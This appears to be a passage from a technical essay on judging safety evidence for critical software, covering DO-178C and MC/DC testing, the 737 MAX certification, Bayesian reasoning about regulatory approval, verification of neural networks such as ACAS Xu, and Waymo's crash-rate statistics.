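| Minor | no analysis in numbers required | D | 26 |

The objectives require plans, reviews, tests and records that link every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. People outside the development team must do some of this work. The failure-rate limit is a hundred times stricter at level A than at level B, but level A has two more objectives. These limits apply to the aircraft's functions, and the software is not assigned a failure rate of its own. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that DO-178C warns against inferring a failure rate from a software level.

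The 10⁻⁹ limit rests on old assumptions. One derivation that Rushby reproduces assumes 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours in total. It also assumes that each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failures. Keeping the expected number of catastrophes in the fleet's life to no more than about one requires each of these 100 failures to have a rate of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour. But the fleet of 1,000 aircraft described earlier flies 10⁸ hours, so if it had 100 such failures, each exactly at the limit, it would have about ten catastrophes.

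The manufacturer's safety analysis produces the software requirements, and DO-178C covers whether the code meets them. Rushby writes in *Aircraft Software Certification* that DO-178B "is about correctness, not safety".

### What MC/DC shows

One objective at level A is for tests to achieve *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC). A decision is a true-or-false expression in the code, and its conditions are the separate parts of that expression. Testers must make every decision and every condition come out both true and false, and must show that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself.

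The A320's spoiler logic, slightly simplified, is a decision with three conditions. The spoilers extend if both landing-gear legs carry enough weight, or if the wheels are turning fast enough. Four of the eight possible combinations are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | Left leg loaded | Right leg loaded | Wheels turning fast | Spoilers extend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
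| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the left leg, tests 1 and 3 only in the right leg, and tests 2 and 4 only in the wheels. Each condition therefore changes the result by itself.

Test 2 closely resembles the state of the aircraft at Warsaw in the seconds after its right wheels touched down. The test passes because the software keeps the spoilers retracted, as its requirements specify. Testers could have achieved complete coverage and tested the situation that contributed to the accident, and still have recorded a success.

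MC/DC has other uses, however. Rushby points out that testers must derive the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code, so they can reach full coverage only if the requirements are almost as detailed as the code. Measuring coverage also reveals code that the tests never reach, which may do something nobody asked for. DO-178B does not state these purposes, so a developer who proposes a substitute for MC/DC may provide thorough testing but lose the other benefits.

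In *A Direct Path To Dependable Software*, Jackson calls modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) extremely costly and says that studies have yet to confirm its benefits. MC/DC tests also can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because testers choose inputs for their effect on a decision in the code, not for how often they occur in service. MC/DC doesn't require any particular timing either, so a test set could satisfy it without including two data spikes 1.2 seconds apart, like those on Qantas Flight 72.

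### Reactors and cars

British nuclear safety claims set a numerical limit on the protection system's probability of failure on demand (pfd). According to Littlewood and Strigini, the whole system at Sizewell B needed a pfd of 10⁻⁷, and a later reactor design, the UK EPR, needed 10⁻⁹. Nobody can test a complete system to those limits. Regulators accepted a pfd of 10⁻³ for the Sizewell B software, so if the software and the simpler hardware channel fail independently, the hardware needs a pfd of 10⁻⁴. The independence assumption is open to all the doubts about backup channels, but an assessor can at least see and challenge it, and testers can check the software's pfd directly.

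Cars in the United States go on sale without regulatory approval. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates defects afterwards and can order recalls. An assessor learns little from this certificate beyond what the manufacturer already believed. The useful evidence comes after the cars are on the road. Jackson notes that NHTSA's databases cover every fatal road accident, about 40,000 a year when he wrote, and that researchers have used such data to link risk to features like the height and stiffness of pickup trucks. He found no comparable collection of data on software failures.

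### The dispute over certification without numbers

Littlewood and Strigini have criticised the aviation approach since the early 1990s. They argued again in 2011 that the authorities require a very low failure probability, accept that nobody can prove the software achieves it, and then certify the software by another method that is insufficient. They acknowledge that some people called this a caricature. The National Research Council partly supports them. It accepts that a better development process can lead to better software, but considers the link too weak to serve as evidence because even the best process can produce seriously flawed software.

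Some defenders of DO-178B have used Littlewood and Strigini's argument against them, saying that if nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹, the authorities are right to certify software without doing so. Littlewood and Strigini reply that a calculation showing only limited confidence is still useful, because society could then decide openly to accept a looser target, at least in the early years of a system's life, instead of overstating the technical evidence to meet a strict one.

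The defenders' best argument is the safety record. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites 27,012 commercial jets in service and nearly 30 years of experience with DO-178B and its successor. In that time, investigators attributed no loss of an aircraft in passenger service to software covered by these standards failing to implement its requirements correctly.

Rushby offers an explanation for how checks on correctness could lead to so few failures. The checks raise the probability of perfection. The probability of failure is then

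P(failure) = P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

Aircraft certification in effect sets the last term to 1, as if imperfect software were sure to fail. If the record showed a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the chance that level A software is imperfect would then have to be about one in a billion, which Rushby does not believe. Software has contributed to one accident with serious injuries and to several incidents, and the programs involved had run for far less than a billion hours. He thinks the true failure rate may be 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. Aircraft manufacturers also test complete systems on a massive scale, which could plausibly bring the last term down to 10⁻³. With both figures, the chance of imperfection would be about one in 10,000.

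Experience could not come close to confirming even that figure. Confirming it at 95 per cent confidence would take about 30,000 separate programs, all free of relevant faults.

A later proposal by Rushby and colleagues is less demanding. It relies on confidence bootstrapping, so an approval needs to justify only the first months of service. Suppose the authorities are 99 per cent confident that the software is perfect and have seen 1,000 failure-free test flights. The worst-case method described earlier then gives at least a 99.3 per cent chance of completing the next 10,000 flights without a failure. The proposal is a reasonable account of what regulators might be doing, but no regulator states that it is 99 per cent confident.

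### What the safety record supports

If all 27,012 jets had flown 3,000 hours a year for the full 30 years, they would have logged 2.4 billion hours. With no losses from coding errors in that time, the upper limit on the rate of such losses would be 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour at 95 per cent confidence. The real limit is higher because the fleet was smaller in earlier years, but this record is still good evidence that fatal coding errors are rare in certified aircraft.

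The record looks less perfect once it includes accidents caused partly by wrong requirements. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* gives four examples in which the software did what its requirements specified: the Warsaw accident, the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, and an A320's runway overrun at São Paulo on 17 July 2007. At São Paulo, one of the aircraft's thrust reversers was already out of order, and the pilot pulled only the other engine's lever into reverse. The software would not deploy either reverser unless both levers were at idle or in reverse.

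With four crashes in 2.4 billion hours, the upper limit rises to 3.8 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. That is still low, but two of the four crashes happened within five months to a single new model. The average failure rate over all aircraft types can therefore be low even if one type is dangerous, just as the average over all demands can be low even if the software always fails in one condition.

The record also does not show how much DO-178B contributed to safety. Rushby lists several other explanations: airlines fly fundamentally similar aircraft, designs change slowly, investigators study every accident, and a small number of experienced companies build most of the systems. He worried in 2011 that manufacturers were sending more software work to companies without that experience and supervising them less closely. If so, a future program could meet the same DO-178B objectives and be less safe.

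### How far approval should move an assessor

Suppose that an assessor is 90 per cent confident that a system is safe, and that a regulator approves 99 per cent of safe systems and 50 per cent of unsafe ones. These figures are invented. After an approval, the assessor's confidence should be

(0.90 × 0.99) / (0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.50) ≈ 94.7 per cent

The approval has roughly halved the assessor's doubt. Other approval rates for unsafe systems give very different results:

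| Unsafe systems approved | Confidence after approval, starting at 90 per cent | Starting at 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 90.0 per cent | 50.0 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 90.8 per cent | 52.4 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 94.7 per cent | 66.4 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 98.9 per cent | 90.8 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 99.9 per cent | 99.0 per cent |

In the top row, the regulator approves safe and unsafe systems equally often, so its approval is no evidence that a system is safe. A long and expensive review does not change this unless it leads the regulator to refuse unsafe systems more often than safe ones.

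The assessor must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the initial 90 per cent confidence came from the test reports that the regulator read, the assessor needs to know how often the regulator approves unsafe systems whose test reports look good. That rate is probably higher than the rate for unsafe systems in general. Much of the benefit of a strict regulator may come before the review, because developers who expect a close inspection take more care. The assessor's initial confidence may already include that benefit.

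Regulators seldom know what share of unsafe systems they approve, and they cannot work it out from recalls alone. Suppose that a regulator has approved 1,000 medical devices, that manufacturers later recall 50 of them as unsafe, and that the other 950 are safe. If the regulator also refused 450 unsafe devices, it approved 10 per cent of the unsafe ones. If it refused only five, it approved 91 per cent. The recall rate is 5 per cent in both cases. A single accident is even less informative, because it shows that a regulator can approve an unsafe system but not how often it does. Jackson describes a radiotherapy machine certified by the US Food and Drug Administration that gave patients in Panama fatal overdoses in 2001, about fifteen years after the Therac-25 accidents.

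Planting errors gives a more direct measurement of how many a review misses. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes a 2018 trial in which a Warwick University group put 48 errors into the requirements and designs of six car functions. Three people checked them separately, one by ordinary review and two with different software tools. Each found all 48, which supports a miss rate of at most about 6 per cent for errors of that kind. One tool, made by the company of one of the paper's authors, also found a 49th error that nobody had planted and that the other two checks had missed. Regulators could test their own reviews in the same way, using trial submissions with unsafe requirements.

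### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX shows how an approval can fail to provide an independent check. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), the size and position of the aircraft's engines led Boeing to add the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software meant to make it handle like earlier 737s. MCAS could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a large surface on the tail. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after take-off on 29 October 2018, as did Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* reports that investigators suspected MCAS had acted on false readings from one sensor.

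In its review of the aircraft's return to service, the FAA (2022) lists reliance on that single angle-of-attack sensor first among the safety issues, followed by MCAS's ability to reset and repeat its commands, and how far it could move the stabiliser.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports the findings of specialists from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions. Boeing's safety assessment classed the loss of MCAS as minor and a more dangerous MCAS failure as hazardous, one step below catastrophic. The classification mattered because the rule against single faults applies to catastrophic failures. The review team later warned that a badly misplaced stabiliser could be hazardous or even catastrophic.

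The assessment also made the limit for hazardous failures easier to meet. It multiplied the probability of the failure by 10⁻³, the probability that the aircraft would be in a certain part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

MCAS itself could therefore fail a thousand times more often than the limit appears to allow. The review team thought the 10⁻³ came from guidance for choosing flight tests and should not have been used in this calculation. The multiplication is valid only if the failure does no serious harm during the rest of the flight. But a false sensor reading can make the software behave as if the aircraft were in an extreme manoeuvre when it is flying normally.

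### Assumptions about the pilots

Boeing relied on pilots to correct an MCAS failure and assumed that they would respond within four seconds, one to recognise the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in that time it would move

4 × 0.27 = 1.08 degrees

which Boeing considered manageable. A pilot who took eight seconds would face twice the movement. Boeing's test of how the aircraft handled with a misplaced stabiliser used a slower rate, 0.2 degrees a second for three seconds, or 0.6 degrees in all. MCAS would have moved it 0.81 degrees in the same time.

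The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the guidance behind the four-second reaction time. The three-second figure dated from decades earlier, when crews watched the autopilot constantly, and was meant for test pilots who knew which fault to expect. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found substantially longer times, even for events they expected. Slow reactions also made recovery harder, because the manual stabiliser wheel needed more force at higher speeds and larger angles. The Boeing engineering simulator the team used did not reproduce those forces.

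The National Research Council recommended in 2007 that, if a safety claim depends on pilots behaving in a certain way, the analysis should include their training and the probability of error. Boeing removed the description of MCAS from the MAX's draft crew manual in about early 2016. The FAA board that assessed training needs did not fully know what MCAS did, so it could not judge whether pilots needed training to handle MCAS failures.

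### Changes and delegated review

Boeing first designed MCAS on the 737 MAX for turns at high speed. During flight testing it extended the system to low speeds, because the aircraft's behaviour near a stall was unacceptable. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing did not update the certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment to describe this extension. The description of MCAS was spread across several documents, many of them revised from those for the previous 737. The FAA received a summary of the hazard assessment too late to influence the design.

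The rule for modified aircraft made such gaps more likely. It allows a manufacturer to reassess only the parts that a change affects, and some requirements for the MAX dated from the original 737's approval in 1967. The review team concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, but that it did not adequately address the combined effect of many changes.

The FAA also lets manufacturers' employees make some approvals on its behalf. Rushby defended a similar arrangement in 2011, arguing that company engineers may know their systems better than outsiders and that it allows more people to take part in oversight. The Joint Authorities Technical Review said that delegation is common around the world and does not in itself make aircraft less safe.

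The FAA initially delegated the acceptance of about 40 per cent of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing and added more later. It also delegated safety documents on MCAS that it had first kept for itself. Boeing's certification organisation had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers. The review team saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing staff who made decisions for the FAA. The team believed closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer MCAS.

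For MCAS, the approval was close to the top row of the table, because reviewers who do not know how a function works are about as likely to accept an unsafe version as a safe one. The same approval could still have been good evidence that the parts of the aircraft the FAA examined closely were safe. An assessor should therefore ask which functions the regulator itself reviewed, which version it saw, and what it assumed about the people operating them.

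### Flying on after the first crash

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for dealing with a stabiliser that moves by itself. Airlines kept flying the model until after the second crash, and the FAA grounded it in the United States on 13 March 2019.

An invented calculation shows how much one crash should change an assessor's mind. Suppose that the fleet had flown 500,000 hours by then. Suppose also that the assessor had been 90 per cent confident that MCAS would cause a crash only once in 10 million hours, and had put the other 10 per cent on once in 500,000 hours. The probability of exactly one crash by that point is 4.8 per cent at the lower rate and 36.8 per cent at the higher one. After a crash caused by MCAS, the assessor's confidence in the lower rate should fall to

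(0.90 × 0.048) / (0.90 × 0.048 + 0.10 × 0.368) ≈ 54 per cent

The chance of another crash in the next 500,000 hours would then be about 32 per cent, unless the new instructions worked.

Regulators' instructions to flight crews do not always work. After a Helios Airways accident in 2005, the FAA required 737 crews to put on oxygen masks whenever the altitude warning sounded. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reports that an FAA inspector later saw a crew at a major US airline leave their masks off when the warning sounded.

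When the FAA decides how quickly airlines must correct an unsafe condition, it compares the calculated risk before the correction with an allowable limit. The review team suggested that, after a fatal airliner accident, the FAA could cut that limit to between 10 and 25 per cent of normal. A lower limit would help only if the calculation also used a new estimate of the failure rate, since the original assessment had assumed the failure would occur once in 10 million hours.

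## Learned components: what carries over and what does not

The FAA's reviewers did not fully know what MCAS did, but Boeing's engineers could have told them. With a neural network, even the engineers who built it may be unable to predict how it will respond to a new picture, although they can see every number in it. An assessor therefore has to ask which kinds of evidence depend on knowing how the system will respond to new inputs.

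### Evidence that ignores the inside of the component

The failure-free bound is the same whether programmers wrote a component's rules or an algorithm fitted them, because it depends only on the number of demands and the number of failures. A classifier that labels 2,995 independently drawn pictures without error has an error rate below one in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence.

However, the bound's conditions are harder to meet. Someone must supply the right answer for every picture. A limit of one in a million takes about 3 million labelled pictures, which is 8,300 hours of work at ten seconds each. The pictures also have to be independent. A camera taking ten pictures a second produces 50 similar ones in the five seconds a car takes to pass a pedestrian, and these are closer to one demand than to 50. Salako and Muhammad treat a monitor's successive decisions as independent but call this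 approximate at best.

Fault trees and STPA also carry over to learned components, because they start from a hazard. An analyst can work out what happens if a detector misses a pedestrian, even without knowing why it would miss one.

### Evidence that weakens or fails

Engineers often cannot test a learned component against a specification because no complete one exists. They can write down when an aircraft's spoilers should extend, but nobody has written down which arrangements of a million pixels show a pedestrian. Engineers use labelled examples instead, which don't define the right answer for unlabelled pictures.

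Code coverage provides almost no evidence about learned behaviour. In a common type of network, each node adds up weighted values from the previous layer and replaces a negative total with zero. A program can run all the nodes through one line of code whose only decision is whether the total is negative. One picture will usually produce both outcomes, so one test can achieve full MC/DC. But if the network has 300 nodes, that test tries only one of 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) conceivable combinations of zero and non-zero nodes.

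An assessor can rarely credibly believe that a perception network is perfect, because its developers usually have a list of images it gets wrong. The worst-case guarantee for possibly perfect software is then useless, and the assessor has to justify some other belief about the error rate.

Changes in the inputs, known as *drift*, also affect programmed software, as Ariane 5 showed. But a learned component has an extra weakness in conditions that were rare in its training data. The algorithm had few examples of them to fit, so the failure probability there is likely to be high. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that a network trained on German traffic signs misread 3.6 per cent of German test signs, 11.8 per cent of Belgian signs and 18.5 per cent of Chinese signs, even though its developers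 had removed the foreign signs with no German equivalent.

Retraining can change the output for any input, which is why an assessor normally has to treat the old record as irrelevant afterwards. A direct comparison of the two versions can recover some of it. Let *d* be the share of demands on which their outputs differ. The new version can fail where the old one succeeded only if the outputs differ, so

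pfd(new) ≤ pfd(old) + *d*

Engineers can measure *d* without labels by running both versions on the same recorded inputs. If the versions disagree on 2,000 pictures out of a million, people need to label only those 2,000 to find out which version was right more often. The result holds only for inputs like the recorded ones.

A tiny change to the input can also flip a network's output. Researchers can alter a picture's pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the network labels it differently. They call the altered picture an *adversarial example*. Not every such example matters for reliability, and *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) argues that testers waste effort on ones that are unrealistic or very rare in use. It proposes searching for those relatively likely to occur in operation.

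### An error rate assembled from small regions

The same group turned this idea into a reliability estimate. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, divide the space of possible inputs into small cells and treat each cell as a condition of use. As before, the error rate is the sum of *P* · *q* over all cells, where *P* is the probability that the next input falls in a cell and *q* is the probability that the network misclassifies an input from that cell. Their main example is a network that sorts points on a square into two classes, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. The method has five steps:

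1. Find the smallest distance between two data points with different labels, here 0.004013, and choose slightly smaller cells. With sides of 0.004, the square contains 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
2. Estimate *P* for each cell by fitting a smooth density to the data.
3. Decide the correct label for each cell. If the cell contains data with one label, use that label. If it contains no data, let the network classify random points from the cell and take the majority answer. If it contains data with both labels, set *q* to 1.
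4. For the other cells, estimate *q* by classifying random points and counting the errors.
5. Multiply, add up, and calculate an upper bound from the variance of the estimates.

The estimated error rate is 0.004891. The plain average of *q* over all cells is lower, 0.002982, because errors cluster near the boundary between the classes, where inputs are also most common. The operational profile adds to a robustness test by weighting each cell by how often its inputs occur.

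The upper bound at 97.5 per cent confidence is less certain. Zhao and colleagues report 0.004899, but their formula gives this value only if the 0.000004 they list as a variance is a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the bound is about 0.0088.

An assessor should also ask why the network got 1.8 per cent of its test points wrong, nearly four times the estimated error rate. Zhao and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the network is robust. But if the test points represent actual use, as the method assumes of its data, the error rate on them is a fair estimate of the error rate in use. Step 3 may explain the gap. If a cell has no data and the network is consistently wrong there, the vote treats the wrong answer as correct, and *q* comes out as zero.

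The method rests on six assumptions:

- The estimates for different cells are independent.
- Inputs with different correct labels are always some minimum distance apart, and the data show what it is.
- The data are a random sample from actual use.
- Every cell smaller than that distance has one correct label.
- The network does better than random guessing in every cell.
- Inputs are spread evenly within a cell.

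Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their independence assumption is hard to justify, and that developers often collect equal numbers of examples from each class, which does not match actual use. They also accept that the network may do worse than guessing in some regions, and that people would then have to label samples from those regions.

The larger obstacle is the number of inputs. If each input is divided into ten ranges, two inputs make 100 cells, but a 32-by-32-pixel colour picture has 3,072 inputs and makes 10³⁰⁷² cells. For such pictures, Zhao and colleagues compressed the data to 16 dimensions and examined only the 23,000 most probable cells, which takes about 43 hours at 6.74 seconds per cell. They estimated an error rate of 23 per cent for a network with a test error of 8.5 per cent, and gave no confidence bound. The method is informative for a component with a few numerical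 inputs, but for cameras it mainly shows what evidence is missing.

### Proofs about the ACAS Xu networks

A component with a few numerical inputs is also the best candidate for formal proof. ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory of certified avionics. They then explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 nodes and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. The networks' outputs can be checked against the correct answers in the table, a reference that perception networks lack.

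Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote a program that looks for an input that violates a stated property. Splitting the problem into every combination of zero and non-zero nodes would be hopeless, so Reluplex lets nodes temporarily break their own rule while it searches, and splits a node into two cases only when repeated repairs fail. If it exhausts the search, the property holds for every input in the range. It checked ten properties, some of them on many networks:

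| Property | Checks | Held | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a limit | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| 2. Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| 3 and 4. Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" | 84 | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10. Consistent advice in one region, such as "strong right" for a near intruder from the left | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
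| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The checks that reached a result took about ten days of computing in total. The violation of property 8 was a real discrepancy between a network and the table, and Katz and colleagues said that retraining would address it. The 35 violations of property 2 were acceptable, because the networks are biased towards their previous advice. So even for this simple function, people had trouble specifying what the networks should do.

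By 2026 this was an easy problem. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools decided all 186 checks in the competition's version, which runs properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per check. The tools found that the property held in 139 checks and failed in 47.

Image classifiers are still much harder. One network in the competition report classifies 83.5 per cent of a set of small test photographs correctly. The winning tool could prove that the network stays correct under any change of up to 2/255 in each pixel value for only 66.0 per cent of the photographs, even though the network was trained to make such proofs easier. After 1,000 seconds per photograph, 6.6 per cent remained undecided. For the traffic-sign networks, no tool proved any of the 45 properties, and the best one found violations of 36. The winning tool also proved all 18 properties set for a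 network with 138 million parameters, so size is not the only difficulty, though some of those properties allowed changes to only a single pixel.

The tools also make mistakes. In the main part of the competition, the winner decided 3,164 checks correctly and gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The fourth-place tool gave 94 such answers. These counts may be too low, because the organisers can recognise a false proof only if some tool produces a valid counterexample.

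### Correct advice and safe flight

Each of the ten properties concerns a single piece of advice, but a collision results from a series of advice. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) therefore analysed the networks together with the movement of the aircraft. They made the problem as easy as possible for the networks by assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Then they worked backwards, one second at a time, from every position in which the two aircraft are at the same height and within 500 feet of each other.

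The search rounded the aircraft's positions, headings and speeds before passing them to the networks, which kept the number of cases finite. It usually found a near collision in less than a minute, and the original networks also failed when the cases were replayed without rounding. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder coming up from behind. The networks output a command to turn, which took the aircraft back into the intruder's path.

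Random simulation would have been a poor way to find these cases. Bak and Tran ran a hundred batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters. When the aircraft started at the same height, a batch contained 17 near collisions on average, mostly between a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. When they started at different heights, the average was 0.07, so a tester who ran one batch would have had a 93 per cent chance of seeing none.

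They could prove only a narrower safety claim. An aircraft that uses the rounded system and flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet a second never comes within 500 feet of the intruder at the same height, under the same ideal assumptions and with the distance checked once a second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. Just below that speed range, at 964 feet a second, they found another failure of the original networks. To rely on the proof, a designer would have to build the rounding into the real system and keep the aircraft within the proven speed range.

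### What the standards ask for

Car makers already had ISO 26262, which covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics but not from a camera system that works as designed and mistakes a white lorry for the sky. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases under the name *safety of the intended functionality*. Salako and Muhammad describe it as a framework for arguing that a function's own limitations do not create unreasonable risk, with measures for design, testing and the period after release. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adapts both documents to AI in road vehicles. UL 4600, an American standard, gives assessors a structure for examining the evidence behind an autonomous product's safety case.

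Developers use AMLAS, a method by Hawkins and colleagues, to build a safety case for the learned component itself. The method covers the component's role in the system, its safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification and the deployment. If a car is required to detect pedestrians at 40 metres in rain, for example, the developers have to show that the training and test data contain enough pedestrians at that distance in rain.

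Aviation has further to go because DO-178C expects developers to trace every piece of code to a requirement, and nobody can do that for an individual weight in a neural network. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) records that EASA issued reports on design assurance for neural networks in 2020 and 2021. In 2024, EASA published a concept paper with guidance for machine learning at levels 1 and 2, in which the system assists people or works with them. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) reports that EASA had not yet issued its regulatory framework for machine learning in September 2025, and expects the framework to be based on the concept paper.

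The detailed process will come from a joint standard, called SAE ARP6983 in America and EUROCAE ED-324 in Europe, which industry, universities and regulators are writing. It describes development as a W, two V-shaped cycles in a row. Engineers first design and validate the learned model, then implement and verify it on the aircraft's own hardware. In the second cycle, they can rely on DO-178C and its counterpart for electronics. Developers expect EASA to accept the standard as a way of complying with its rules. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) dates the open consultation to 2025. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) reports that on 2 October 2026 EUROCAE still listed the document as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026.

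An approval under these documents will be harder to interpret than one under DO-178C. Airlines have used software approved under DO-178C or its predecessor, DO-178B, for nearly 30 years. Learned components have no comparable record, so an assessor cannot yet say how often an unsafe one would meet every objective.

### Guards or measured performance

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby argue in *Assurance of AI Systems from a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that designers should place as little trust as possible in learned components. Conventional assurance requires engineers to understand a critical component's behaviour almost completely, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning. They would therefore check each learned component with run-time monitors, called *guards*, that engineers can assure by conventional means.

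Littlewood and Rushby's calculation for a complex channel and a simple one also applies here, with the network as the complex channel and the guard as the simple one. Testers measure how often the network gives dangerous advice, the assessor judges how likely the guard is to be imperfect, and nobody has to explain how the network works. ACAS Xu would suit this design because it receives distances, angles and speeds as numbers, which a short conventional program could use to detect that a turn would take the aircraft back into an intruder's path. Aviation researchers are pursuing similar designs, which *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) presents as a way to certify neural networks.

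Many guards need learned perception themselves, a difficulty that Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge. A program that checks whether a car's path is free of pedestrians needs their positions. If it gets them from the same network that planned the path, and that network misses a pedestrian, the program will approve a path that hits them. A second network may help, but one trained on similar pictures will probably have trouble with the same ones as the first. Radar can detect a solid object without recognising it, but a guard that brakes for every solid object would also brake for harmless ones.

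The opposing view is that performance measured on a large enough scale can justify trusting a learned component without a guard. Its supporters can point out that the failure-free bound can be calculated without understanding the component, and that conventional certification does not measure a failure rate for software. They can also compare the component with whatever it replaces. Suppose that doctors miss 1 per cent of tumours on a certain kind of scan, and that a classifier misses 20 of 10,000 confirmed tumours, or 0.2 per cent (upper limit 0.29 per cent at 95 per cent confidence). Refusing to use the classifier because nobody can explain it would leave more tumours undetected.

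That argument is sound for the average patient, provided the 10,000 cases represent future ones. It is weaker for a patient whose scan comes from a type of machine that was rare in the sample. Bak and Tran make a similar objection to the usual measure for collision avoidance, which compares the number of near collisions with and without the system over many simulated encounters. A system can score well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened, just as ACAS X failed in some simulated encounters where TCAS succeeded. A regulator might still accept such a system if the total number of collisions falls far enough.

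Much of the disagreement depends on how strict the target is. With reliable labels and stable conditions, measured performance can be enough to show that a system meets a limit of one in 1,000 or one in 10,000, but no system can be shown to meet 10⁻⁹ per hour this way. For programmed software, simplicity, review and proof can provide part of the missing evidence. These are mostly unavailable for a large network, so the case for guards is much stronger when the target is strict. That case depends on the guard being able to measure the hazard without learned perception. Where that is impossible, designers can restrict the system to conditions where a simple sensor is enough, such as low speeds on a fenced site, or the people responsible can openly accept a looser target.

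## Automated driving: judging a fleet's record

For driverless cars, the looser target is usually to do less harm than the human drivers they replace. The cars use learned perception to avoid people and other vehicles, so their failures can kill, but their makers do not have to show a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, has the largest public record, with 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026.

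### How many miles the comparison needs

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel before their record showed anything about injuries and deaths. In 2013, US roads saw 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. By the failure-free formula, showing a death rate no worse than that at 95 per cent confidence takes

3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

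without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. The same claim about injuries takes only 3.9 million miles, or two months.

Showing an improvement takes much longer. Let λ₀ be the human rate and λ₁ the fleet's true rate. Kalra and Paddock calculate the distance as

*n* = λ₁ · ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

where 1.645 sets the confidence at 95 per cent and 0.842 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement. If the cars cause 20 per cent fewer deaths, *n* is about 11 billion miles. If they cause 5 per cent fewer, it is 215 billion.

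*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such formulas rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection matters little for a 20 per cent improvement, because the fleet would have about 99 deaths in 11 billion miles. But for a fleet that causes 80 per cent fewer deaths, the formula gives 177 million miles, which is less than the 275 million needed even if no one dies. An exact calculation gives about 580 million miles, with up to two deaths allowed. Showing that a fleet is much safer can therefore take far less driving than the often-quoted billions of miles.

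### Waymo's injury record

Waymo publishes its crash reductions and the number of crashes avoided, from which the underlying counts follow. The intervals here are calculated from those counts and treat the human rate as exactly known:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82 per cent | 79 to 85 per cent |
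| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82 per cent | 77 to 85 per cent |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95 per cent | 85 to 99 per cent |

Chance cannot plausibly explain differences this large. If the figures are misleading, the comparison must be flawed, especially in its expected crash counts.

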